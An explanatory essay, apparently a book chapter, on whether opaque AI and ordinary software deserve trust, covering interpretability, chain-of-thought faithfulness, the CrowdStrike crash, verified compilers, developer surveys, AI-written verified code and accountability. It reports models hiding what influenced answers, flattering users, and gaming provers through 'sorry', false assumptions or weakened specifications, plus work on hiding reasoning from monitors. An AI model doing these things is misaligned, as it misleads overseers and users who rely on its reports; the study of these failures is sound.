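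Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for important decisions people should use models they can understand from the start instead of explaining black boxes. If a simple explanation agrees with a black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the person affected cannot tell which group they are in. An explanation that agreed in every case could replace the black box.

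Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues used records from Florida to find a short list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
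- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can apply them by hand and see what they leave out, or object to their use of age and sex.

Rudin maintains that a model people can understand need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of offences. She also argues that on many problems a large number of different models do about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. This argument is convincing for tables of records but much weaker for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her group has built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, and their accuracy is close to that of ordinary networks. But opaque layers still calculate how similar two parts are, so the user can see that the network matched one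 wing to another but not what made them alike. Her evidence does not cover large language models.

Explanations seem easier to get from language models, because anyone can ask for them, but a convincing explanation is no evidence that the stated reasons produced the decision. Edward Lee, who argued that certainty and intelligence conflict, also warned against relying on these explanations. He and a visiting researcher gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to justify various possible decisions, and it usually produced a convincing case for whichever decision they named. The experiment was informal, and a good lawyer can argue either side too. Lee expected companies to train models specifically to give convincing explanations, which was one reason he opposed enforcing a legal right to them.

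In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the change. In such cases, the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote before answering mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so about 39 per cent of the time. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer, though newer models may do better and a hint is a special kind of influence.

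In the 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. One group of units inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. It had learned to calculate and to describe calculation from different examples, and nothing in its training made its description match the method it used.

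Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, suppressing the readable words inside a model harmed its school mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, which suggests that it relied partly on the written steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written steps. Inspecting the reasoning is therefore worthwhile for long tasks, such as planning an attack on a computer, but not for judgements that a model can make without writing anything.

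### Better decisions or only more confidence

An explanation can improve reliability if it leads to a prediction that somebody can check. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, deliberately using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its results, including two mistakes, to 27 students with some training in machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the output, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Anyone who suspects that the classifier relies on snow can test this with a picture of a husky in snow, and can fix the fault by collecting different training pictures.

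The study made detection easy, since snow is visible and the researchers had planted it. In later experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations did little to help people find a false cue they did not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background.

Explanations can also help to predict failure in a new place. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in X-rays from two American hospital systems. One had far more pneumonia patients than the other, so a network could score well by recognising where an X-ray came from. Heat maps highlighted small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, which differ between hospitals. On new X-rays from the same two systems, the network ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 93 per cent of the time. At a third hospital this fell to about 82 per cent.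 The test there established the failure, and the heat maps suggested a cause and a reason to expect the same trouble elsewhere.

Explaining a recommendation often just makes people more willing to accept it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to follow the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the system's answer and its confidence level.

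Fully understanding a model may not help people catch its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some participants could see how much the formula added for each bedroom or bathroom, and they became better at predicting its estimates, at least when it used only two quantities. But they were worse than the others at noticing when the formula was badly wrong, as with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that all the numbers had distracted them.

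## Whether ordinary software was more reliable, and whether trust has fallen

People who say that deep learning erodes trust in computing assume that computing used to deserve more trust and that people trust it less now. Kai Riemer of the University of Sydney stated the first assumption explicitly in a Sydney Business Insights article from around 2018. He argued that rigorous debugging and testing make traditional software reliable but cannot do the same for deep learning. One of his reasons was that a traditional program reports an error when it receives an input it does not recognize, whereas a network always returns one of its possible answers, however strange the input.

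Many ordinary programs don't reliably report an error when they receive input they can't handle, though careful programmers write programs that do. On 19 July 2024 an ordinary security program received such an input and, instead of reporting an error, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

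### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Falcon, a program from the American company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a single fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates what Falcon looks for by sending out files of detection rules, without changing the program itself. Each kind of rule has a fixed number of fields, and each field contains either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

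CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting mistake:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new kind of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Testers put a wildcard in the 21st field, so the program never had to look at the missing value. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had a wildcard there too.
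3. On 19 July the company sent out a rule with a specific pattern in the 21st field. A separate checking program compared the rule with the definition, which allowed 21 fields, and approved it.
4. Falcon looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

The mistake was elementary, and checking the list's length would have prevented the crash. But neither CrowdStrike's tests nor the Windows certification tests caught the mistake. Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they played no part in the failure.

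The definition with 21 fields was a small but precise specification, and nobody had checked that the program agreed with it. Most software lacks even a specification like that, and, as Hoare conceded, hardly any software has been proved correct.

### What proof has added

Researchers have tested ordinary and verified compilers in the same way, so compilers show what difference a proof makes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, so they did not need to know the correct output in advance. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and the majority usually showed which. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct output, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of mistake,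 such as using a variable before giving it a value, that leave a program without any defined meaning.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs previously unknown to the compilers' developers. Every ordinary compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including several compilers used for safety-critical devices. One version of GCC, a very widely used compiler, translated a tiny function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Proof could not have prevented many of these bugs at the time, because nobody had written down precisely what the faulty steps should do.

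CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved most of its translation steps correct. Csmith found six mistranslations in it, all from an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two further bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so the processor described in the proof differed slightly from the real one. Csmith also caused a few crashes. In about six years of processor time, it found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, although it found some in the middle stages of every other compiler tested. Testing cannot rule out bugs there, but the same tests found bugs in the other compilers within hours.

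Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, whereas Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs often fail together. Yang's group suggested that the compilers differ too much internally to share mistakes, but their method would miss a mistake that every compiler made.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. In more than eight months of searching, they found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers stay in agreement, although mature systems without proofs have many. They did find 16 other bugs, 11 of them in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. One system, Verdi, crashed when it received only part of a client's request,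 because it was written to expect each request in one piece. Verdi also erased its old data from the disk before the new data was saved, so a crash between the two steps could lose both.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines of another system, IronFleet, so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the verifier still accepted it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not require the filter. A user who assumed that it did would have misunderstood what the proof covered, even though the proof was valid.

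Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes, so the exact numbers matter little. But in both studies proof was very effective where it applied, and nearly all the remaining bugs lay outside what had been proved. Hardly any other software has been formally proved correct, so whatever reliability it has must come from other methods.

### Repairing code and retraining networks

One of those ways was repair, as Hoare had pointed out, and CrowdStrike's response shows why it can work. On the day of the crash, its programmers wrote a check that compares the number of fields in a rule's definition with the number of values the program supplies. They applied it to every other kind of rule and found no further mismatch. Six days later they made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. They also added tests with a specific pattern in every field of every existing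 kind of rule. CrowdStrike claims that this failure can no longer happen, which is believable for this one mistake.

The makers of a network that detects pedestrians cannot repair it in this way. If it misses people in carnival costumes, they can only add pictures of costumes to the training data and retrain the network, which may also change how it handles everyone else. They also cannot search the network for similar mistakes, so they have to guess what else it might miss and collect pictures of that too.

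An improved score doesn't show how many new mistakes retraining caused. If the old network made 300 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures and the new one makes 200, retraining may have corrected 100 mistakes and caused none, or it may have corrected 250 and caused 150 on pictures the old network got right.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured a side effect of this kind in 2023. They asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June of that year, whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent. The June version did better on questions that required combining several facts, so the update had not simply made the model worse. Part of the fall came from the June version no longer working through the steps when asked to, so it may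 still have been able to recognise primes. But a company that had relied on the March version for this task would have had a useless program in June, and could not have traced the cause without OpenAI's records.

In April 2025 another update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, although the model had done well in the company's standard tests. OpenAI fixed this by restoring the previous version, which works for any software but removes an update's improvements along with its faults.

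Changes to written code can also cause new faults. The compiler LLVM silently mistranslated about 0.17 per cent of Csmith's test cases in version 2.2 and 7.5 per cent two versions later. But its developers could trace each reported bug to particular lines and fix it, and by version 2.8 the rate had fallen to 0.0002 per cent. Csmith's programs are unusual, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. They do show how much a long series of separate repairs can improve a program. Engineers who retrain a network can also test it for old mistakes before release, but they have much less control over what else changes.

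### More use and less trust

Programmers work with both ordinary software and AI, so a decline in trust could show up in their opinions. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. In 2025 it asked how much they "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work. The table compares the 2025 answers (Stack Overflow, 2025) with those from 2024, which come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) and Tech Brew (2025).

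| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the whole survey | about 65,000 | about 49,000 |
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the tools' accuracy | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust the tools' accuracy | 31% | 46% |

This looks like a large fall in trust, but much of it may come from a change in who answered. In 2025 nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about trust, including people who used no AI tools. In 2024 only about 37,000 people answered the question about trust, compared with about 61,000 for the one about use, which suggests that Stack Overflow put it only to users. In 2025 about 78.5 per cent of respondents were users. If all the others distrusted the tools, then among users

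33 / 0.785 ≈ 42 per cent trusted them, and

(46 − 21.5) / 0.785 ≈ 31 per cent distrusted them,

almost exactly as in 2024. Non-users were probably not so unanimous, so trust among users probably did fall, but by less than ten percentage points.

The sample also favoured Stack Overflow's most active users, because the site recruited people mainly through its own channels (Waters, 2026). Programmers who now ask a chatbot instead may have stopped visiting the site, in which case the remaining users would be more sceptical. The number of responses fell again in 2026, to 30,903.

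Stack Overflow published the 2026 results on 6 October. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily check its work, but only 6.6 per cent trust it for important decisions. Because these answers depend on stated conditions, they can't be compared with the 33 per cent from 2025. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reported that only 17.2 per cent use no AI tools. But Our World in Data explains that the question about use has also changed, from AI tools in the development process to AI tools or agents at work.

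If programmers really are using AI more while trusting it less, they may be sensibly cautious, or they may depend on tools they would rather not use. The 2026 answers fit caution, because they show people trusting AI where they can catch its mistakes. The most common complaint in 2025 also fits caution, since 66 per cent of those who answered complained of AI solutions that were almost right. People who have learned that a tool makes such mistakes should trust its accuracy less, even if the tool has improved.

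However, not everyone acts on their distrust. The software company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. Of these, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in this result. Some of the developers who don't always check may also do so whenever a mistake would matter.

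There is less evidence that people depend on the tools reluctantly. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 49 per cent of people who used AI every day trusted it, compared with 30 per cent of weekly users. The heaviest users are therefore not mostly people who distrust the tools, though this may be because people who trust a tool use it more. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), one engineer said that his manager did not push him to use AI but that he would fall behind his industry if he stopped. These surveys do not show how many others feel the same, because figures on use and trust do not explain why people keep using tools they distrust.

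### The public, and computing in general

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They treated trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. About 66 per cent of respondents used AI regularly, and 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that had also been surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. Part of this change may be because people were thinking of different technology. In 2022 many people would have associated AI with film recommendations or face recognition, and by 2025 with chatbots that make things up.

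Wider use of AI does not always go with lower trust, as a comparison between countries rather than years shows. In emerging economies, 80 per cent of people used AI regularly and 57 per cent trusted it, while in advanced economies the figures were 58 and 39 per cent.

Nobody seems to have measured whether distrust of AI has spread to computing in general. The nearest evidence is a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, which asks people whether they trust various kinds of business to do what is right. In 2024, 76 per cent trusted technology companies but only 53 per cent trusted AI companies, down from 61 per cent five years earlier. People apparently distinguish AI from the rest of the industry, but this question doesn't measure whether they trust the companies' programs to work.

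Researchers could track trust in computing by asking the same people every year how much they trust AI and ordinary programs, such as the one that keeps track of their bank balance. Even if trust in both fell, AI might not be the reason. Someone in Britain may distrust computers because of Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose errors contributed to wrongful convictions. A traveller stranded in July 2024 may distrust them because of the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airlines.

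## Programs written by AI and checked by proof

Large language models are opaque, but the programs they write are ordinary code, which people can sometimes prove correct. Models now write a great deal of code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. According to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), Google put its share at over 30 per cent in early 2025. Both companies sell AI programming tools and decided for themselves what to count, so the figures are only a rough guide.

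*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, and the average developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21. These figures don't measure quality, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat.

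That is mildly reassuring, but people can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Many defects also do not lead to a reversal, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Other studies found that quality suffered. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, and found a lasting rise in code complexity and in warnings from automatic checkers. In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. That assistant was very weak by current standards, but people who use better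 ones could still be overconfident.

Careful review would catch some of these faults, but it takes time, and a proof could replace part of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, people closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review.

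### A proof for a short function

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, describes how AI and formal verification could work together in small steps:

1. A person or a model writes part of the specification in a form that a prover can use.
2. The model writes code that should meet it, along with any hints the prover needs.
3. The prover tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input.
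4. If it fails, it reports which property it could not prove. The model or the person then corrects the code, the specification or both, and the prover tries again.

"Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI system and letting it write the code. Meyer adds "vibe-contracting", in which the model also helps write the contracts, his word for specifications attached to the code.

Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list *a*, and produces this:

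```
largest(a)
  precondition:   a contains at least one number
  postcondition:  (1) the result is one of the numbers in a
                  (2) no number in a is greater than the result

  m := 0
  i := 0
  while i < length of a
    invariant:    (A) m is one of the first i numbers
                  (B) none of the first i numbers is greater than m
    if the next number is greater than m, set m to that number
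    i := i + 1
  return m
```

The precondition must be true before the function runs, and the postcondition must be true afterwards. The loop invariant, like the equation in Hoare's division program, must be true before the first round and after every round.

The prover rejects this version because (A) is false before the first round, when *i* is 0 and so *m* cannot be one of the first *i* numbers. The mistake is real, since the function returns 0 for the list −5, −3. Testing only lists of positive numbers would never reveal it.

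The model can repair the function by starting with *m* equal to the first number and *i* equal to 1. The precondition guarantees that there is a first number, so (A) and (B) are true at the start. Each round of the loop compares *m* with the next number and keeps the larger, so both stay true. When the loop stops, *i* equals the length of the list, so (A) and (B) have become (1) and (2).

### Why the author matters less

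This proof would be just as valid if the model had guessed it. Lean, like Isabelle, has a small core program that checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. A model that produces 99 bad proofs and one good one therefore wastes a lot of computing time but does not get a false theorem accepted. Similarly, Sha's verified component made it safe to use an unverified sorting program. Dafny and Meyer's own tool, AutoProof, require more trust because they rely on large automatic provers instead of a small core.

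Models may also generate code that bypasses the checker. Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and Dafny lets them assume a statement without proving it. If the statement is false, anything can be proved from it, including the postcondition. Bursuc and colleagues used a program to search for such tricks and did not let the models change the specifications. Somebody has to set up these precautions, but they are the same for every program and do not require understanding the model.

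On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. For these, mathematicians do not have to trust the model or follow its argument, but they still have to read the Lean theorem, including its definitions, and decide whether it matches the claim in the manuscript. Lean also does not assess whether a result is new or interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those line by line, as they would a colleague's work, and the 1979 complaint that nobody can bear to read machine-made proofs may well apply to hundreds of manuscripts.

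### How often models succeed

Bursuc's group collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them translations of the same problem. They tested nine models on "vericoding", their term for writing a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. Dafny is a programming language whose prover finds most of the proof steps itself. Verus offers similar automation for Rust, a language for operating systems and other software close to the hardware, where a proof has to deal with details such as numbers that grow too large for the machine. In Lean, the model has to supply much more of the proof.

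Five months later, *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test that uses the same specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages.

| Programs with accepted proofs | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, best single model | 42.9% | 24.7% | 14.3% |

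The last row comes from three different models, and the one that did best in Lean had far more attempts than the others. Gemini 3 Flash, with the same number of attempts in each language, scored 40.3, 24.7 and 7.8 per cent.

Zhao's group counted a program only if another language model judged that it used the requested algorithm. Without this condition, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 55.8 per cent in Dafny. Some of the rejected programs were cheats, but others had valid proofs and used a simpler, slower algorithm that met the specification, which set no requirement for speed.

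These scores depend heavily on effort. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 solved 14.3 per cent of the 189 Lean problems in Verina, with five attempts at each. In *WybeCoder* (2026), the same model solved 64.6 per cent, with a better method of verification and up to 16 agents working for 32 turns each. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for proving theorems, claimed 96.8 per cent in 2025, according to the references in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). Zhao and colleagues mention that Harmonic also reported errors in a tenth of Verina's specifications. Unless somebody corrected these first, even a perfect score would not mean that every program did what people wanted.

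Newer models would probably score higher on all these tests, but the tests consist mostly of short, separate functions. *Vero* (2026) tests AI agents on 43 larger projects in Lean, each made of several modules that have to work together. The strongest agent met over 80 per cent of the individual specifications, but it did much worse at keeping a whole project consistent and failed to find the invariants that several parts share. Most ordinary software also consists of modules that have to work together, so the high scores on single functions overstate how close models are to producing verified software.

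### Hallucination loops

People can also work with a model and a prover together. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers two hours to repair nine faulty programs. All of them could use AutoProof to check their repairs, and ten could also consult GPT-4o mini. The 15 without AI repaired more programs correctly and submitted fewer wrong repairs, and nobody with AI completed the hardest task.

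Recordings of the sessions suggested one reason, which Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The model would propose a plausible repair, and the prover would reject it. The programmer, believing that the answer was close, would then try a variation or ask for a similar suggestion, sometimes repeating this until giving up. The prover's rejection showed that a repair had failed but not that the whole approach was wrong, so programmers lost time, though they at least knew that they had not succeeded.

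The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. Inexperienced programmers did better with AI and experienced ones did better without it, but each of these groups had only a few members. By chance, all four volunteers who failed to turn up were in the AI group, which upset the random assignment. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and stronger models seem to make better use of a prover's error messages. In the tests by Zhao's group, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of repair, while a weaker open model soon stopped improving.

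### A proof of the wrong thing

The main objection to Meyer's remedy is that a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and a model may have written the specification too. The prover rejected the faulty version of `largest` because of (A), but a model told to make the proof succeed could delete (A) and clause (1) of the postcondition. The postcondition would then require only that no number in the list is greater than the result. The faulty program meets this requirement for every list, so the prover would accept it even though it still returns 0 for −5, −3.

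Other weak specifications allow even worse programs. For example, a sorting program that only has to produce a list in increasing order can return an empty list every time. Any program satisfies the postcondition "true".

Models sometimes write specifications that are too weak to rule out incorrect programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model's specification for a function that should swap capital and small letters and leave all other characters alone. The specification covered only small letters and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would have passed. When Bursuc's group inspected a sample of successful programs, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, including some written by people, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original.

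A model can also copy a program's mistake into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models had written for incorrect programs. The verifier usually rejected the program. When it accepted one, the model had more often copied the mistake than written a specification that was merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, copied mistakes accounted for 82 per cent of the wrong acceptances. With `largest`, a model might write that the result is 0 if every number is negative. The program would then satisfy its specification, and the proof would make the mistake harder to notice, because people tend to stop looking once they see that a program is verified.

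De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised much the same objection in 1979, but then the person who wanted the program, or a colleague, usually wrote the specification. If a model writes the specification, perhaps nobody has thought about what the program should do in every case.

### Testing the specification

The simplest reply is for people to read the specification. For `largest`, this means reading a precondition and two clauses instead of the loop and its invariants. The difference is greater when the code is long and complicated but its purpose is simple, as with a fast sorting program. But for the French railway's payroll, with its thousands of pay rates, the specification would be nearly as long as the program, and a reader could easily miss a wrong rate in either.

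Software can help with the reading. One way is to test whether the specification excludes wrong answers. For example, the weak specification of `largest` allows the answer 0 for the list −5, −3, so it is missing a requirement. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes using this method with Claude Opus 4.5 and Dafny. In some attempts, the prover accepted a program whose postcondition was too weak, and the tests exposed the fault. The researchers tested four programs with faulty specifications this way, and the model corrected all four when given the resulting error messages.

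Dijkstra's objection to testing has less force for specifications. A rare bug in a program may affect one input in a billion, but a specification with a missing clause usually accepts a huge number of wrong answers, so trying a few well-chosen wrong answers has a good chance of revealing the omission. *AfterVibe* (2026) summarises research showing that running examples also catches errors in specifications that another language model overlooks as a judge. Both the specification and its tests could still omit a rare exception that nobody thinks of, such as a special pay rate for one group of employees.

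Another method plants mistakes in copies of the program and scores the specification by the share of those copies it rejects. For the letter-swapping function, the model's weak specification scored 0.36 and an exact one scored 0.94. The empty one scored 0.09, but only because the prover could not complete an unrelated check. A low score shows that a specification is weak but not what to add. For some of their hardest problems, Zhao's group instead removed clauses from the specification one at a time to confirm that each was necessary.

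The strictest check on a model's specification is a proof that it is equivalent to a trusted one. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems that requires this proof. The check is useful for comparing models, but a programmer who already has a trusted specification does not need the model to write another.

Hiding the program from the model that writes the specification would probably also help, because the program's mistakes could not then mislead the model. The same misunderstanding could still affect both the program and the specification, as it did for some of the students who wrote Knight and Leveson's programs. Meyer combines tests and proofs with support from AI agents, according to ACM's *Software Verification in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the announcement of one of his talks.

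A weak specification can still be useful if people know what it leaves out. Trying to prove that CrowdStrike's Falcon never reads past the end of a list would have exposed the mistake behind the crash of July 2024, even though such a proof would not show that the program's results are right.

### Whether verification will become common

In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. He argued mainly that verification has been rare because proofs take so much labour, most of which would disappear if models could write them. The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Hallucinations would not matter, because the proof checker rejects invalid steps. Kleppmann also expected demand to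 grow, since he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If models wrote the proofs, the difficult part would be writing the specification, and he thought the pace of change would depend more on the profession's habits than on technology.

The first half of the argument has held up fairly well. In June 2024 the best model could supply the hints that Dafny needed for 68 per cent of a set of existing programs, and by September 2025 another model managed 89 per cent. But proofs still take a lot of work. The WybeCoder result allowed a model up to 512 turns on a single short program. A proof also has to change whenever the program does. *KVerus* (2026) reports that verifying a real, changing project, such as the Rust operating system Asterinas, remains labour-intensive, partly because the verification tools themselves change quickly.

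Software engineers' habits may be the larger obstacle. In January 2025, 28 researchers met in Japan to discuss when people can start to trust automatically generated code. The organisers, Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla, report in *Trusted Automated Programming* (2025) that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications and that large systems usually have none. Meyer considers writing requirements as hard as programming, though in a different way. He also puts coding at only 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of professional software, which limits what a company can save by automating it.

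Kleppmann's prediction is therefore most plausible for software whose purpose is easy to state and seldom changes, such as compilers, encryption and the programs that read common file formats. Much other software depends on these, so verifying them would be valuable even if it led to nothing else. The prediction is less plausible for a company like the one that doubled its pull requests, because its developers add features every week and would have to specify precisely what each one should do.

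## Who answers when an opaque system fails

Neither a proof nor a good record guarantees that a system will never fail, so people who rely on it also need to know what will happen when it does. Passengers board aircraft partly because they expect investigators to find the cause of any crash, the manufacturer to correct it, and somebody to compensate the injured. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a failure in this way. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and perhaps punish it. Under this definition, a company that issues a statement after an accident but takes no questions is not accountable.

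### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was eroding as computers took over more tasks. She described four barriers to it: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. She later joined Cooper's group to examine how machine learning had changed each barrier.

"Many hands" means so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who caused a failure. Several teams write a program, which depends on software from other companies and runs on hardware that may also be at fault. A trained network also involves the people who collected and labelled the pictures, chose the measure of success and picked the best of many training runs. Often another company has already trained the network for general use. If the pedestrian network overlooks people in wheelchairs, the training pictures may not have included any, the developers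 may have looked only at average accuracy, or the supplier may have failed to say what its network was unsuitable for. Cooper and colleagues think people can trace such harms to their source, though with difficulty.

Bugs become a barrier to accountability when programmers excuse them as inevitable. In ordinary software this excuse weakens over time, because better tools and habits make more mistakes avoidable. Few programmers would now excuse a program that reads past the end of a list, as CrowdStrike's Falcon did. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, since nobody expects a network to be right every time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a network that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed cancer as an expected error.

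The people responsible for a system can also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A measured or guaranteed error rate makes this easier because it looks like a natural property of the system, although people chose the network and decided that it was good enough. By accepting an error rate of 6%, they accepted about 600 wrong answers for every 10,000 patients.

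This criticism is fair, but an expected error is not always somebody's fault. If doctors would have been wrong about 1,000 of the same patients, using the network may have been the responsible choice, and a patient it misdiagnosed is like someone who suffers a known side effect of a good drug. The developers should have to justify using a network with that error rate on those patients without a further check.

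Ownership without liability is the practice of claiming strong property rights in software while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for it. According to Cooper and colleagues, companies that sell learned systems have gone further. Some cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse independent audits of their systems. Others blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

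### Horizon

Secrecy can prevent accountability even when the makers of a program understand how it works. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who run most of the branches, had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed in their cash. Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for example, the subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 at a second branch when the screen appeared to freeze. She pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded the money four times, and the branch seemed to be £24,000 short.

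An earlier law would have made such records harder to use in court in England and Wales. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law, consulted on dropping this requirement. The Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it might not have been.

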